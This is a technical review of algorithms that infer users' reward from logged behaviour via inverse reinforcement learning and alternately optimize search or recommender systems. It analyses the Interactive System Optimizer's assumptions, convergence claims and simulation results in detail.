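# Algorithms that infer users' reward from behaviour and optimize a system for it in alternation

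## What it means to infer a user's reward and optimize a system for it

An interactive system, such as a search engine, recommender or digital assistant, responds to each action of a user. Designers usually improve such a system by choosing a number that stands for quality, such as clicks per query, and keeping the changes that raise it. Some researchers have tried to get the number from users' behaviour instead. Their algorithms record how people use the system, infer a function that those people seem to be maximizing, change the system to score higher on that function, and then record again. The function that users are assumed to maximize is the *user reward*. The algorithms have no direct access to it, so they use an estimate, the *inferred reward*.

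The designers of a search engine, for example, can log every query, click and reformulated query, and the time between them. The log doesn't show whether the person found what they came for, and few people leave a rating.

Clicks are an obvious but unreliable substitute for knowing whether a search succeeded. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026), trained judges reviewed whole search sessions, with video, and marked each query as a success or a failure. Of the 1,895 queries that ended without a click, 53.2% had succeeded, as happens when the answer is already on the results page. Of the 5,009 queries with a click, 6.5% had failed. The sample deliberately overrepresents difficult sessions, so these rates don't describe search traffic as a whole, but the error is still big enough to affect decisions. In one experiment,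 a new ranking model raised the click measures while the predicted number of successful searches without a click fell. A team watching only clicks would have seen a clear gain.

More careful rules have the same problem. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) counts a click followed by a very short stay, or a similar query typed within about five minutes, as a sign of dissatisfaction. This is sensible on average but can misjudge individual sessions. In an example from *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction* (2018), someone who wants to register an Apple ID searches for "apple" and clicks an advertisement, tries "apple id registration" and lands on advice about lost passwords, then adds the word "tutorial" and finds the steps. The session ended well despite its many clicks and query changes. The right result can also depend on who is searching.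 In an example from *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2017), a child who searches for "panda" clicks a picture and an adult clicks the Wikipedia page. A click count records both as successes, so an assistant that can give only one answer can't use it to choose between them.

Relevance scores come from judges who rate how well each document matches a query, so they don't depend on clicks. But they measure the retrieval system, and Smith and Kantor's *User Adaptation* cites several studies that found only a weak relationship between a system's performance and its searchers' success. Smith and Kantor hypothesized that people compensate for a bad search engine by searching differently.

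Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, add that a hand-made objective is expensive to maintain and rarely carries over from one task to another. They propose the Interactive System Optimizer, which infers the objective from logs. They say it needs no domain knowledge, meaning that a designer doesn't have to supply any information about the task or its users beforehand. How far this is true depends on what goes into the inference.

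### A search session as a Markov decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process, a description of someone who acts step by step in surroundings that respond partly at random. It has five parts, and for the search engine Li and colleagues fill them in roughly like this:

- The *states* are the system's responses: the start page, a results page, a document.
- The *actions* are what the user can do there, such as run a query, click a result or reformulate.
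- The *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A new ranking is a change to $T$, since the same query now leads to a different results page.
- The *reward* $r(s)$ is a number for what the user gains by reaching state $s$. It is missing from the log.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a document worth 1 is worth 1 if the user reaches it in one step and 0.81 if it takes three.

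A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the *value* of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards it earns on average. A user's *best response* is a policy with the highest value under the current transition function. The log consists of *trajectories*, each a recorded sequence of states and actions from a session.

Optimizing the system then means changing $T$ so that users can reach a higher value. Real systems limit how $T$ can change. For example, a travel site cannot send a visitor straight to a finished hotel booking, because it needs the payment details first. Without such limits, the problem would be trivial, because the system could jump to the best state at once.

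So far the user acts and the system is the environment, but these roles can be reversed. The system then acts by choosing the next page to show. Its state is the current page together with what the user has just done there, and the user's policy determines the transitions because it determines what the user will do with the next page. Most earlier work on search and dialogue used only this reversed form, which suits reinforcement learning (improving a policy by trial and error against a reward) but requires the designer to write the reward. The Interactive System Optimizer uses both forms. It treats the user as the actor to infer the reward, since the user is the one being rewarded, and then treats the system as the actor to optimize it.

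### Reading a reward off behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour, assumes that it is good or nearly good, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the standard treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterizes all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Together these rewards make up the *feasible set*. A reward $r$, written as a list with one number per state, belongs to it exactly when, for every action $a$,

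$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} r \succeq 0.$$

Here $T_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities for a user who follows the observed policy, $T_a$ is the table for a user who takes action $a$ in every state, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\succeq 0$ means that no entry is negative. The product $(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} r$ is the value of each state to a user who keeps following the observed policy. So the condition requires that, from every state, the next state under the observed policy is on average at least as valuable as under any other action.

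This requirement is weak because a constant reward satisfies it for any behaviour. If every state has the same reward $c$, including the state of having finished the session, then every state is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$. All actions then lead to equally valuable states, so the left-hand side is zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, mentions the special case in which the reward is zero everywhere.

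Rewards that distinguish between states can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose that users on a results page always click through to an article and never reformulate, and that the session ends after either step. The inequality then implies only that the article is worth at least as much as a new results page. Values of 1 for the article and 0 for the new page would fit, but so would 1 and 0.9. Now suppose the designers try a layout in which the link fails half the time and leaves the user on a dead page worth nothing. Clicking is then worth 0.5 on average, so users should keep clicking if a new results page is worth 0, but reformulate if it is worth 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make the general point in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that rewards that explain the same behaviour may lead to different policies in a new setting. This matters for an algorithm that optimizes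 a system, because it keeps producing new settings.

Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by preferring rewards that make the observed action much better than the next-best one, and that are small and mostly zero. These preferences make the answer usable, but the designer chooses them, and the data do not support one choice over another. Watching the same user in different surroundings can provide more evidence. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a learner whose own policy sets the surroundings in which a human acts. Each new policy adds its own copy of the inequality, so the set of feasible rewards can shrink but never grow, and there are theorems on how far it can shrink.

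All this assumes a user who never makes a mistake, which no search log will bear out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the strict requirement with a probability. They describe each state by numerical features $f$ and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them, with weights $\theta$. Where actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory $\zeta$ is

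$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ adds up the features along the trajectory, so that $\theta^\top f_\zeta$ is its total reward, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Among all the distributions that reproduce the average features in the log, this one has the greatest entropy, which is to say that it commits itself to nothing else. (Where outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the transition probabilities, an approximation that holds if the randomness has little effect on behaviour.)

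Suppose there are two routes to an answer, with total rewards of 1 and 0. The model gives the better route a probability of $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73, and the worse one about 0.27. Inference works from the choices back to the rewards, so if the user took one route in 730 of 1,000 logged sessions, its reward is higher by about 1. The frequency of mistakes therefore indicates how much the user cares. However, rewards of 11 and 10 would give the same 0.73, so the log still can't be used to identify a constant added to both rewards. With many trajectories, the algorithm adjusts the weights until the average features predicted by the model match those in the log.

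In 2017 Li and colleagues applied this method to 4,694 visitor sessions from an archaeological museum, separately for children and adults. The exhibit topic "death" got a weight of 0.65 for children and 0.13 for adults, which they attributed to children's curiosity about scary things. I am inclined to doubt that explanation because the children's weights are higher for seven of the eight topics, and adding a constant to every topic's weight doesn't change how sessions of equal length rank by reward.

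Death comes sixth of eight in the children's ranking and seventh in the adults'. The researchers also chose the topics, time bands and other features themselves, which is a modest use of domain knowledge.

A closely related model randomizes single actions instead of whole trajectories. A *Boltzmann-rational* user picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows the user approaches optimality. If two actions have values 1 and 0, the user picks them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 again at $\beta = 1$, and picks the better one more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

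The two models can lead to different inferred rewards from the same log. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first step. The trajectory model assigns each route a third of the traffic. The action model splits the traffic in half at the first step, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. If users actually spread evenly across the routes, an algorithm that assumes the action model with $\beta = 1$ will infer that the two routes with the shared step are each worth about 0.69 more than the third. This difference comes entirely from the assumed model of the user. In practice, the models' predictions may differ little. On 7,403 held-out taxi trips in Pittsburgh, the trajectory model's predicted routes matched 78.8% of the distance driven and the action model's matched 77.3%.

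### When to infer and when to optimize

An algorithm can infer the user's reward once and then optimize the system for it. It can also alternate, collecting behaviour, inferring the reward and optimizing the system in each round, as the Interactive System Optimizer does. Or it can update its estimate of the reward continuously while it acts, like the robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). That robot shares a human's reward but does not know at first what it is.

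Inferring the reward once and optimizing the system for it once takes the least work, but it can fail. One reason is that the optimized system takes users to states where the reward was estimated from little data. If no logged session includes a page with a direct answer, the inferred reward for such pages is guesswork, and an optimizer will favour them if the guess is high.

The best evidence on this comes from language models, which are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward model to their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. These explicit judgements are easier to interpret than clicks. But as training goes on, the answers become less like the ones people compared, and the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality that people would see stalls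 or falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the original answers may not be enough to reach the best policy. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, in which case fitting it as well as possible to the original answers generally doesn't give the best fit on the new ones.

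Ideally, one would refit the reward model after every update, but Ackermann and colleagues consider that computationally infeasible and refit it in stages. They collect no new judgements, and instead reweight the old comparisons by how likely the current model is to produce those answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four full rounds with new comparisons each time in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The gap between predicted and true reward tended to shrink from round to round but remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of handling the data.

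Neither experiment tests the other reason for failure, that users change their behaviour in response to the system. The reweighting assumes that people judge a given pair of answers the same way as before, and Wolf and colleagues used a large fixed reward model in place of human judges.

Some changes in behaviour are harmless. In a maze example from Kleine Büning and colleagues, the learner unlocks doors and the human takes a different path depending on which doors are open. One unchanged reward explains both paths, as long as the algorithm knows which doors were open. Inferring the reward is harder when people act with the algorithm in mind. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and varied what they were told about how it learned. Those told that it learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9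 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour in this way on real platforms, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid being flooded with more of the same. An algorithm that treats a missing "like" as indifference will infer the wrong reward for such a person, and more data of the same sort will not correct it.

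Statisticians study the general problem as performative prediction, where deploying a model shifts the data it was fitted to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, writes the shifted data as a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the deployed model's parameters $\theta$. The usual response is to retrain repeatedly, which *Performative Prediction* (2020) treats as a search for an equilibrium, a model that is optimal for the data it brings about. Another round of retraining would change nothing at an equilibrium, but the system may still be bad, since a search engine that stops showing some kind of page also stops collecting data on it. Something similar happened in Li and colleagues' 2020 simulations. When the system had few constraints on how its states connect, successive rounds of optimization sent most users through the same states, and the logged trajectories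 became so alike that the inferred reward got worse.

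## The Interactive System Optimizer: the algorithm step by step

Li and colleagues' 2017 museum study inferred rewards but did not change the museum. In *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Grotov and colleagues (2018) added the Interactive System Optimizer (ISO), a procedure that changes the system to suit the inferred reward. They tried it on a simulated grid of 36 states in which the system could move a user from any state to any other. Li (2019) outlined the project for a doctoral consortium under the same title. In 2020, Li and colleagues added a list of assumptions, limits on how the system can respond, and a version in which neural networks represent the user, the system and the reward.

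### Seven assumptions

Three of the assumptions in the 2020 paper concern the system and four concern its users:

1. The system's goal is to give users the best experience, by maximizing what they gain and reducing their effort.
2. Designers can improve the system gradually, one step after another. It is of some use from the start but leaves much room for improvement.
3. Designers can change how the system responds, but users still have to go through some obligatory steps.
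4. Users have a reason to continue as long as they get some value from the system.
5. Users behave in roughly the same way and share a notion of utility that a single function can approximate.
6. Users try to maximize that utility.
7. Users don't have to give feedback. Their actions are implicit signals of satisfaction or frustration.

The algorithm assumes that all users share one utility, so it can treat the whole log as if one person had produced it. The museum data give some reason for caution, because exhibits about the army ranked fourth of eight topics in the adults' inferred reward and seventh in the children's. About three quarters of the sessions came from adults, so a single reward fitted to everyone would mostly reflect the adults. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding user features to the state, but leave that to future work.

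Instead of using ratings, the method assumes that people who keep using the system are benefiting from it. That is often true, but people also keep using a system when they are rewording a query because nothing works.

Li and colleagues favour gradual change because people find it hard to follow sudden redesigns, and they cite earlier studies of menus and search results as evidence. But the algorithm doesn't limit the size of a step, and it can replace every response in a single round. Only the neural-network version discourages large changes, with a penalty that grows as the new system's responses move away from those of the initial system.

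### The objective

ISO looks for the transition function under which the users' best response has the highest value:

$$T^* = \arg\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; \max_{\pi} V_T^{\pi}.$$

Here $V_T^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ when the system responds according to $T$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transition functions that the designers can build. Users choose $\pi$, designers choose $T$, and both maximize the same reward.

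This objective rates a system by what a fully adapted user can get from it and doesn't count the time users spend learning. A cluttered interface with a powerful shortcut can therefore score higher than a simple one, even if most people would take months to find the shortcut.

ISO alternates between two steps. It improves the system while holding the users' policy fixed, then lets the users respond to the new system. This avoids working out the users' best response to every candidate system, which solving the problem directly would require.

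### One round

A round goes as follows:

1. **Log.** People use the current system, and the designers record trajectories of states and actions, without rewards.
2. **Infer the reward.** Maximum entropy IRL fits a weight to each feature of a state. For larger problems Li and colleagues use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward by training a network to tell real users' actions from simulated ones.
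3. **Compute the users' policy.** A reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best behaviour under the inferred reward and the current transition function.
4. **Swap the roles.** The system becomes the actor and the user becomes its environment.
5. **Optimize.** Reinforcement learning improves the system's policy against the computed user policy.
6. **Install.** The improved policy becomes the new transition function.
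7. **Let users adapt.** People get used to the new system, and the next log begins.

The third step is needed because the optimizer has to predict what users would do on pages that few of them have seen, and the log has little data on those pages. The drawback is that a mistake in the inferred reward distorts both the optimizer's goal and its prediction of how users will behave.

The swap produces the reversed decision process described earlier:

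| | User as actor | System as actor |
|---|---|---|
| State | current page $s$ | current page and the user's action, $(s,a)$ |
| Action | $a$ | next page $s'$ |
| Policy | $\pi(a \mid s)$ | $T(s' \mid s,a)$ |
| What happens next | the system serves $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ | the user takes $a'$ with probability $\pi(a' \mid s')$ |
| Reward | $r(s)$ | $r(s)$ |

A policy for the system is a rule for what to serve after each page and action. A transition function is the same kind of rule, so the installation step only has to copy the policy into $T$.

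In the 2018 version, Li and colleagues mistakenly multiplied the user's action probabilities by the old transition probabilities at this step. If the old system served a page only 10% of the time after some action, the probabilities of everything that could follow that page added up to 0.1 instead of 1, which put rarely served pages at a disadvantage. The 2020 version drops the extra factor.

The swapped problem is also larger than the original. One of the 2020 simulations has 64 states and 4 actions, which gives the system 256 states and up to 64 possible responses in each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of responses could become extremely large in a real application.

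### An earlier version of the role swap

*Learning to Design Games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) had already described the same swap. In its "dual" decision process, too, the state is the agent's state and action, the action is the agent's next state, and the transition function is the agent's policy. The paper states that each trajectory has the same probability in both processes, so the expected return is also the same. This equality justifies using any method for improving a policy to improve an environment.

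Zhang and colleagues use it to derive a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the transition function:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log T_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right].$$

$J$ is the agent's expected return and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. Following the gradient makes transitions to valuable states more likely.

Zhang and colleagues use their method to generate mazes that are hard to solve. The environment changes to lower the agent's return, the agent retrains, and the environment changes again. They don't need to infer the reward, because it is the negative of the path length. ISO instead changes the environment to help the agent, and it infers the reward from behaviour. Li and colleagues say that treating an interactive system as a changeable environment is novel, and they don't cite Zhang and colleagues. Judging by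 the two papers, the new part is combining the swap with an inferred reward.

The expectation in the gradient is over the states users visit and the actions they take. If users never take some action, the gradient provides no signal for improving the system's response to it.

### Where the alternation can stop

Li and colleagues write that the rounds continue until the users and the system both stop changing. Their 2020 paper has no proof that this happens or that the result is good. The following example and proof were derived independently.

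Suppose users on a start page can take two actions. Action $a$ leads to page P, worth 1, with probability 0.9. Action $b$ leads to page R, worth 3, with probability 0.1. Otherwise, either action leads to an empty page, N, worth 0. The session ends after any of these pages. The designers can change the probabilities, but they can't serve R after $a$ or P after $b$. At first $a$ is worth 0.9 on average and $b$ is worth 0.3, so the user picks $a$.

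Suppose also that the optimizer has the true reward. It improves the system for the user's policy, "always $a$". Serving P every time raises the value from 0.9 to 1. The user never picks $b$, so the response to $b$ has no effect on this value, and an optimizer that improves only the responses users visit doesn't change that response. The user then compares 1 with 0.3 and stays with $a$. Nothing changes in the next round, and the loop stops at a value of 1.

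An optimizer that plans for every state and action also computes the best response to $b$, which is to serve R every time. The user now compares 1 with 3, switches to $b$, and gets 3.

Both optimizers solve ISO's single-round problem, since both systems are worth 1 to a user who always picks $a$. The systems differ only in how they respond to an action that the user never takes, and the objective for a fixed user policy does not constrain that response.

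Teams of cooperating agents can get stuck in a similar way. In an example from Bertsekas (2019), *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Their joint penalty is 2 if they differ, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if both choose 1. If both start at 0, neither can reduce the penalty by switching alone, so improving one agent at a time leaves both at 0. In the paper's reformulation, the agents move in order, and the second sees the first's choice. The second agent then needs a reply to 1 as well as to 0. Once it answers 1 with 1, the first agent can safely switch. ISO's role swap has this structure, since the system sees the user's action before it responds. But the structure helps only if the optimizer prepares replies to actions that the user isn't taking yet.

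In 2018 Li and colleagues argued that ISO converges to a unique optimum. They update the system by value iteration, a standard planning method, and assume that users do the same. Value iteration is a contraction, meaning that each step shrinks the distance to the solution by at least a fixed proportion, and they conclude that "a combination of contractions is a contraction". However, each side's updates contract towards the best value against the other side's *current* behaviour, and this target moves whenever that behaviour changes. A contraction also has only one fixed point, whereas the loop that improves only visited responses can stop at 1 or at 3. The conclusion is still correct with a known reward and value iteration, which plans for every state, but it needs a different proof.

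### Convergence with a known reward

Assume there are finitely many states and actions, $\gamma < 1$, and the system can independently choose the next state for each state $s$ and action $a$ from an allowed set $C(s,a)$. Let $V(s)$ be the value of continuing from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ there.

At a fixed point, neither side wants to change. Since the system plans exactly for every state and action,

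$$Q(s,a) = \max_{s' \in C(s,a)} \left[ r(s') + \gamma V(s') \right].$$

Since the user plays a best response, $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$. Putting the two together gives

$$V(s) = \max_a \max_{s' \in C(s,a)} \left[ r(s') + \gamma V(s') \right].$$

This is the joint Bellman equation, the optimality condition for a single planner who controls both the user and the system. When $\gamma < 1$, its only solution is $V^*$, the highest value that any combination of user policy and system can achieve from each state. Every fixed point is therefore globally optimal.

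The alternation also gets there. Let $V_k$ be the users' value after they have adapted in round $k$. In the next round the system plans against their current policy, which can't make that policy worse in any state. The users could now take any action once and then go back to their old policy. If they choose the action well, this alone gives them at least

$$\max_a \max_{s' \in C(s,a)} \left[ r(s') + \gamma V_k(s') \right],$$

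and their new best response is at least as good. Comparing this with the equation for $V^*$ gives

$$\max_s \left[V^*(s) - V_{k+1}(s)\right] \le \gamma \max_s \left[V^*(s) - V_k(s)\right].$$

Each round thus multiplies the largest gap to the optimum by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, at most about 12% of the initial gap remains after 20 rounds. A related theorem in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers larger teams of agents that choose their actions based on one another's, under further assumptions.

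It is a strong assumption that the system can choose each response separately. This holds in a simulation with a fixed list of allowed next states, but a real search engine has a ranking model whose parameters affect thousands of pages at once. Suppose that a single setting $q$ controls both responses in the example, so that $a$ leads to P with probability $1-q$ and $b$ leads to R with probability $q$. The original system has $q = 0.1$. While the user picks $a$, the best setting is $q = 0$, and the loop stops at a value of 1 again, even with a known reward and exact planning. The best system overall has $q = 1$ and a value of 3.

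Small steps towards $q = 1$ wouldn't look promising either. The user's best value is the larger of $1-q$ and $3q$, which falls from 0.9 to 0.75 as $q$ rises to 0.25, and then climbs. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018) make both points in general terms in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, where they optimize a policy and its environment together for a known reward. They note that when the designer's options are limited, there may be no single transition function that is best for every state and action, and that a method that accepts only guaranteed improvements may miss the global optimum, because reaching it can require passing through worse systems.

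### The trap returns when the reward is unknown

In the earlier version of the example with separate responses, the algorithm now has to infer the reward. The user always picks $a$, so the log contains P in 90% of sessions, N in 10%, and R in none.

Even if the algorithm had the correct values for P and N, the log would barely constrain R's reward, $x$. Action $a$ is the better choice as long as $0.1x \le 0.9$, so every value of $x$ up to 9 fits the log, including negative ones. If the estimate of $x$ is above 0, an exact planner serves R after $b$, and the user switches to $b$ and gets 3. If the estimate is below 0, the planner always serves N after $b$, so the user has even less reason to try $b$, and the loop stops at 1.

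Maximum entropy IRL leads to the second outcome. Its fitting procedure lowers a weight whenever the model predicts the feature more often than it occurs in the log. Suppose that every state has its own weight. R never occurs in the log, but the model always gives it some probability, so every step of the fitting lowers its reward. The reward of N levels off relative to that of P, because N occurs in a tenth of the sessions. If the fitting runs for long enough, R's reward ends up below that of the empty page. A penalty on large weights would stop the fall at a point that depends on how strong the designer makes the penalty.

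More sessions of the same kind don't help, but users who make mistakes do. The better people are at using the original system, the less their behaviour reveals about how to improve it. A Boltzmann-rational user with $\beta = 1$ picks $b$ about 35% of the time in that system and so reaches R in 3.5% of sessions, while a user with $\beta = 10$ reaches R about once in 4,000 sessions.

Users who adapt slowly cause a different error. Suppose the system already serves R after every $b$ and P after every $a$, but users keep picking $a$ out of habit. An algorithm that assumes they have fully adapted will conclude that R is worth no more than P, although it is worth three times as much.

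### Pages that the system serves often

The formula for inferring the reward can also make a page look better than it is. Li and colleagues print the probability of a trajectory as $\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)/Z(\theta)$, the formula for actions with certain outcomes. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues add the transition probabilities:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta, T) \approx \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta,T)} \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

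*X-MEN* (2022) explains the second formula as the probability of choosing the trajectory times the probability that the transitions lead to it. The interactive systems in the 2018 and 2020 papers respond at random, so they need the second formula, but both papers print the first.

For example, suppose a page has only one button, which leads to P 90% of the time and to N 10% of the time, and the user doesn't care which. Under the printed formula, P can be nine times as common only if its reward is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Under the second formula, the transition probabilities account for the whole difference, and the two rewards come out equal. The user never had a choice between the two pages, so the frequencies reflect only the system's behaviour.

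Repeating the loop compounds this error, because the optimizer serves P more often when P looks popular. If P then appears 99% of the time, its apparent advantage grows to $\ln 99$, or about 4.6.

Li and colleagues may have meant the formula as shorthand. Ziebart and colleagues' procedure for computing expected visits does include the transition probabilities, so code that follows it would avoid this error.

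But the second formula is also flawed. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it describes people who seek out risk, as if they could make an unlikely outcome happen by wanting it enough. In the original $a$/$b$ system with the true rewards, the formula gives a probability of 0.37 to picking $b$ and reaching R. No user could achieve that, because picking $b$ leads to R only a tenth of the time. The formula also predicts that 53% of users pick $b$, although $a$ is worth three times as much on average.

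Gleave and Toyer present maximum *causal* entropy as the remedy. It randomizes only over the user's actions and takes the system's responses as given. In the example it predicts that 35% of users pick $b$. The transition probabilities still appear in the likelihood, but their term doesn't depend on the reward, so the method doesn't infer that a page is rewarding just because the system serves it often. Li and colleagues use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning for their neural-network version, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Gleave and Toyer point out that many of that method's key results hold only when outcomes are certain, and in the neural-network version the system draws the next state at random.

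The causal method also escapes the trap in the original example, though more by luck than by evidence. If all three pages start with equal rewards and the user always picks $a$, the fitting lowers N eight times as fast as R, because $b$ mostly leads to N. R ends up above N, so the planner serves R after $b$ and the user gets 3. If R is instead worth 1.5 and appears after half of the choices of $b$, the user still picks $a$, since 0.9 is more than 0.75, but the fitting puts R below N. The planner then serves the empty page after $b$, and the loop stops with the user getting 1.

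## The Interactive System Optimizer: what the simulations show

The examples above show how ISO can fail, but not how often. Li and colleagues tested it on simulated users whose true reward they knew, so they could check whether the system really got better.

### A system with 64 states

The main test, from 2020, used 40 randomly generated systems, each with 64 states and 4 actions. A random quarter of the states had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. Each action in each state could lead to 2, 8 or 32 next states, depending on the version of the test. The optimizer could change the probabilities of these next states but couldn't add new ones.

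In every round, the users produced 15,000 sessions of 30 to 40 steps, and the algorithm inferred a separate weight for each state. The loop ran for 120 rounds with 32 successors and for 90 rounds with 2 or 8, so a single system could use 1.8 million sessions. The score was the average value that an optimal user would get under the true reward.

Li and colleagues also ran the loop with "oracle rewards". In this condition, the algorithm received the exact score of every session and used a regression on the states visited to recover the true reward of each state. The optimizer was the same, so if the algorithm does worse when it has to infer rewards from behaviour, the difference comes from the inference.

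The simulations included two kinds of noise in user behaviour. In the first, 20% or 60% of the sessions came from an adversarial user, who always took the action that an optimal user was least likely to take. In the second, all users were trying to do well, but at each step they had a 20% or 60% chance of taking an action other than the best one.

The table gives the final values, with the share of the oracle's gain in brackets.

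| | 2 successors | 8 successors | 32 successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial system | 2.92 | 1.98 | 1.50 |
| Oracle rewards | 4.08 | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| Optimal users | 3.86 (81%) | 4.04 (92%) | 2.45 (35%) |
| 20% adversarial sessions | 3.83 (78%) | 3.94 (88%) | 2.52 (38%) |
| 60% adversarial sessions | 3.71 (68%) | 3.41 (64%) | 1.92 (15%) |
| 20% wrong actions | 3.90 (84%) | 4.06 (93%) | 2.40 (33%) |
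| 60% wrong actions | 3.72 (69%) | 3.83 (83%) | 1.96 (17%) |

The "improvement" column in the original table is easy to misread because it gives the final value as a percentage of the initial one. With 32 successors, the oracle's value goes from 1.50 to 4.21, which the table lists as 281% although the rise is 181%. In the 2018 paper, the column with the same name gives the rise itself.

A little noise did no clear harm. In three of the six comparisons, users with 20% noise ended up with a better system than optimal users. Mistakes can be informative, as in the earlier example, but these differences are small and may be due to chance. Li and colleagues tested each final value against the initial one, but did not test the different kinds of user against each other.

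### Why more freedom made the result worse

An optimizer with more successors to choose from has more ways to help users. With 32 successors instead of 2, it did slightly better when given the true reward but much worse when given an inferred one. Li and colleagues attribute the worse result partly to the sessions becoming too similar.

The optimizer directs as many actions as it can to the states with the highest inferred reward. With 2 successors per state-action pair, any given state is a possible next step for only about 3% of pairs, so users stay spread out. With 32, it is a possible next step for half of them. If the optimizer always chooses the available successor with the highest inferred reward, half of all actions lead to the top-ranked state and another quarter to the second. In about a third of states, all four actions then lead to one of these two. The users' choices hardly affect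 where they end up, so the next log contains little evidence of what they want.

ISO also infers the reward from only the latest log. Pooling the logs from all rounds, which worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments with language models, would keep the evidence from the more varied early sessions. The algorithm would then have to account for how the system behaved in each round.

Li and colleagues found the same thing in 2018 when they plotted one inferred reward after the first round and again after the 200th. The estimate matched the general shape of the true reward at first but later got worse, even though the system's value had gone up. This is possible because the optimizer only needs accurate estimates for a few good states that it can send everyone to. But the final estimate would be a poor guide to a redesign that used other states.

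Similar sessions probably do not fully explain the weak result with 32 successors. In the 2018 test, the unrestricted 36-state system allowed even more freedom, yet the loop achieved 89% of the oracle's gain with optimal users.

Another likely cause is that the first log already contained little evidence about the users' reward. The scores are consistent with a discount factor of 0.8. A quarter of sessions would start in a rewarded state, and if every later step also reached one, the average value would be $0.25 + 0.8/(1-0.8) = 4.25$, close to the oracle's 4.21. Someone choosing actions at random would get about $0.25/(1-0.8) = 1.25$. In the initial systems with 32 successors, an optimal user gets only 1.50, so choosing well adds just 0.25, compared with 1.67 in those with 2 successors. With 32 successors, all four actions lead to much the same mixture of states, so a preference for one of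 them reveals little about the reward.

### What an arbitrary reward might have achieved

Every final value in the table is significantly higher than the initial one. That doesn't prove that the inferred reward caused the improvement, because optimizing a system for any reward also makes it more predictable. At first, each action leads to one of several states at random. The optimizer makes each action always lead to whichever of those states has the highest value under the reward it is optimizing. Users can then learn exactly where each action leads and pick the one they like, even if that reward is unrelated to what they want.

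Running the optimizer with a randomly generated reward could separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues don't report such a control. The estimates below, which are not from their papers, assume a discount factor of 0.8.

Suppose that each action leads to one fixed state, picked at random. The chance that none of the four actions leads to a rewarded state is $0.75^4$, so at least one of them does in $1 - 0.75^4$, or about 68%, of states. A user who only looks one step ahead would get about

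$$0.25 + \frac{0.8 \times 0.68}{1 - 0.8} \approx 3.0.$$

An optimal user does better by also considering where each state leads next. In a large system of this kind, the value of a state follows

$$V = r + 0.8 \max(V_1, V_2, V_3, V_4),$$

where $r$ is 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, and $V_1$ to $V_4$ are independent values with the same distribution as $V$. Solving this numerically gives an average of about 3.7. In a system with only 64 states, paths soon return to the same places, so the figure is approximate.

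It applies best to the test with 2 successors, because an optimizer with a random reward would still spread users over many states there. The initial value in that test was 2.92, and ISO reached 3.86 with optimal users. An arbitrary reward might therefore have produced most of the gain.

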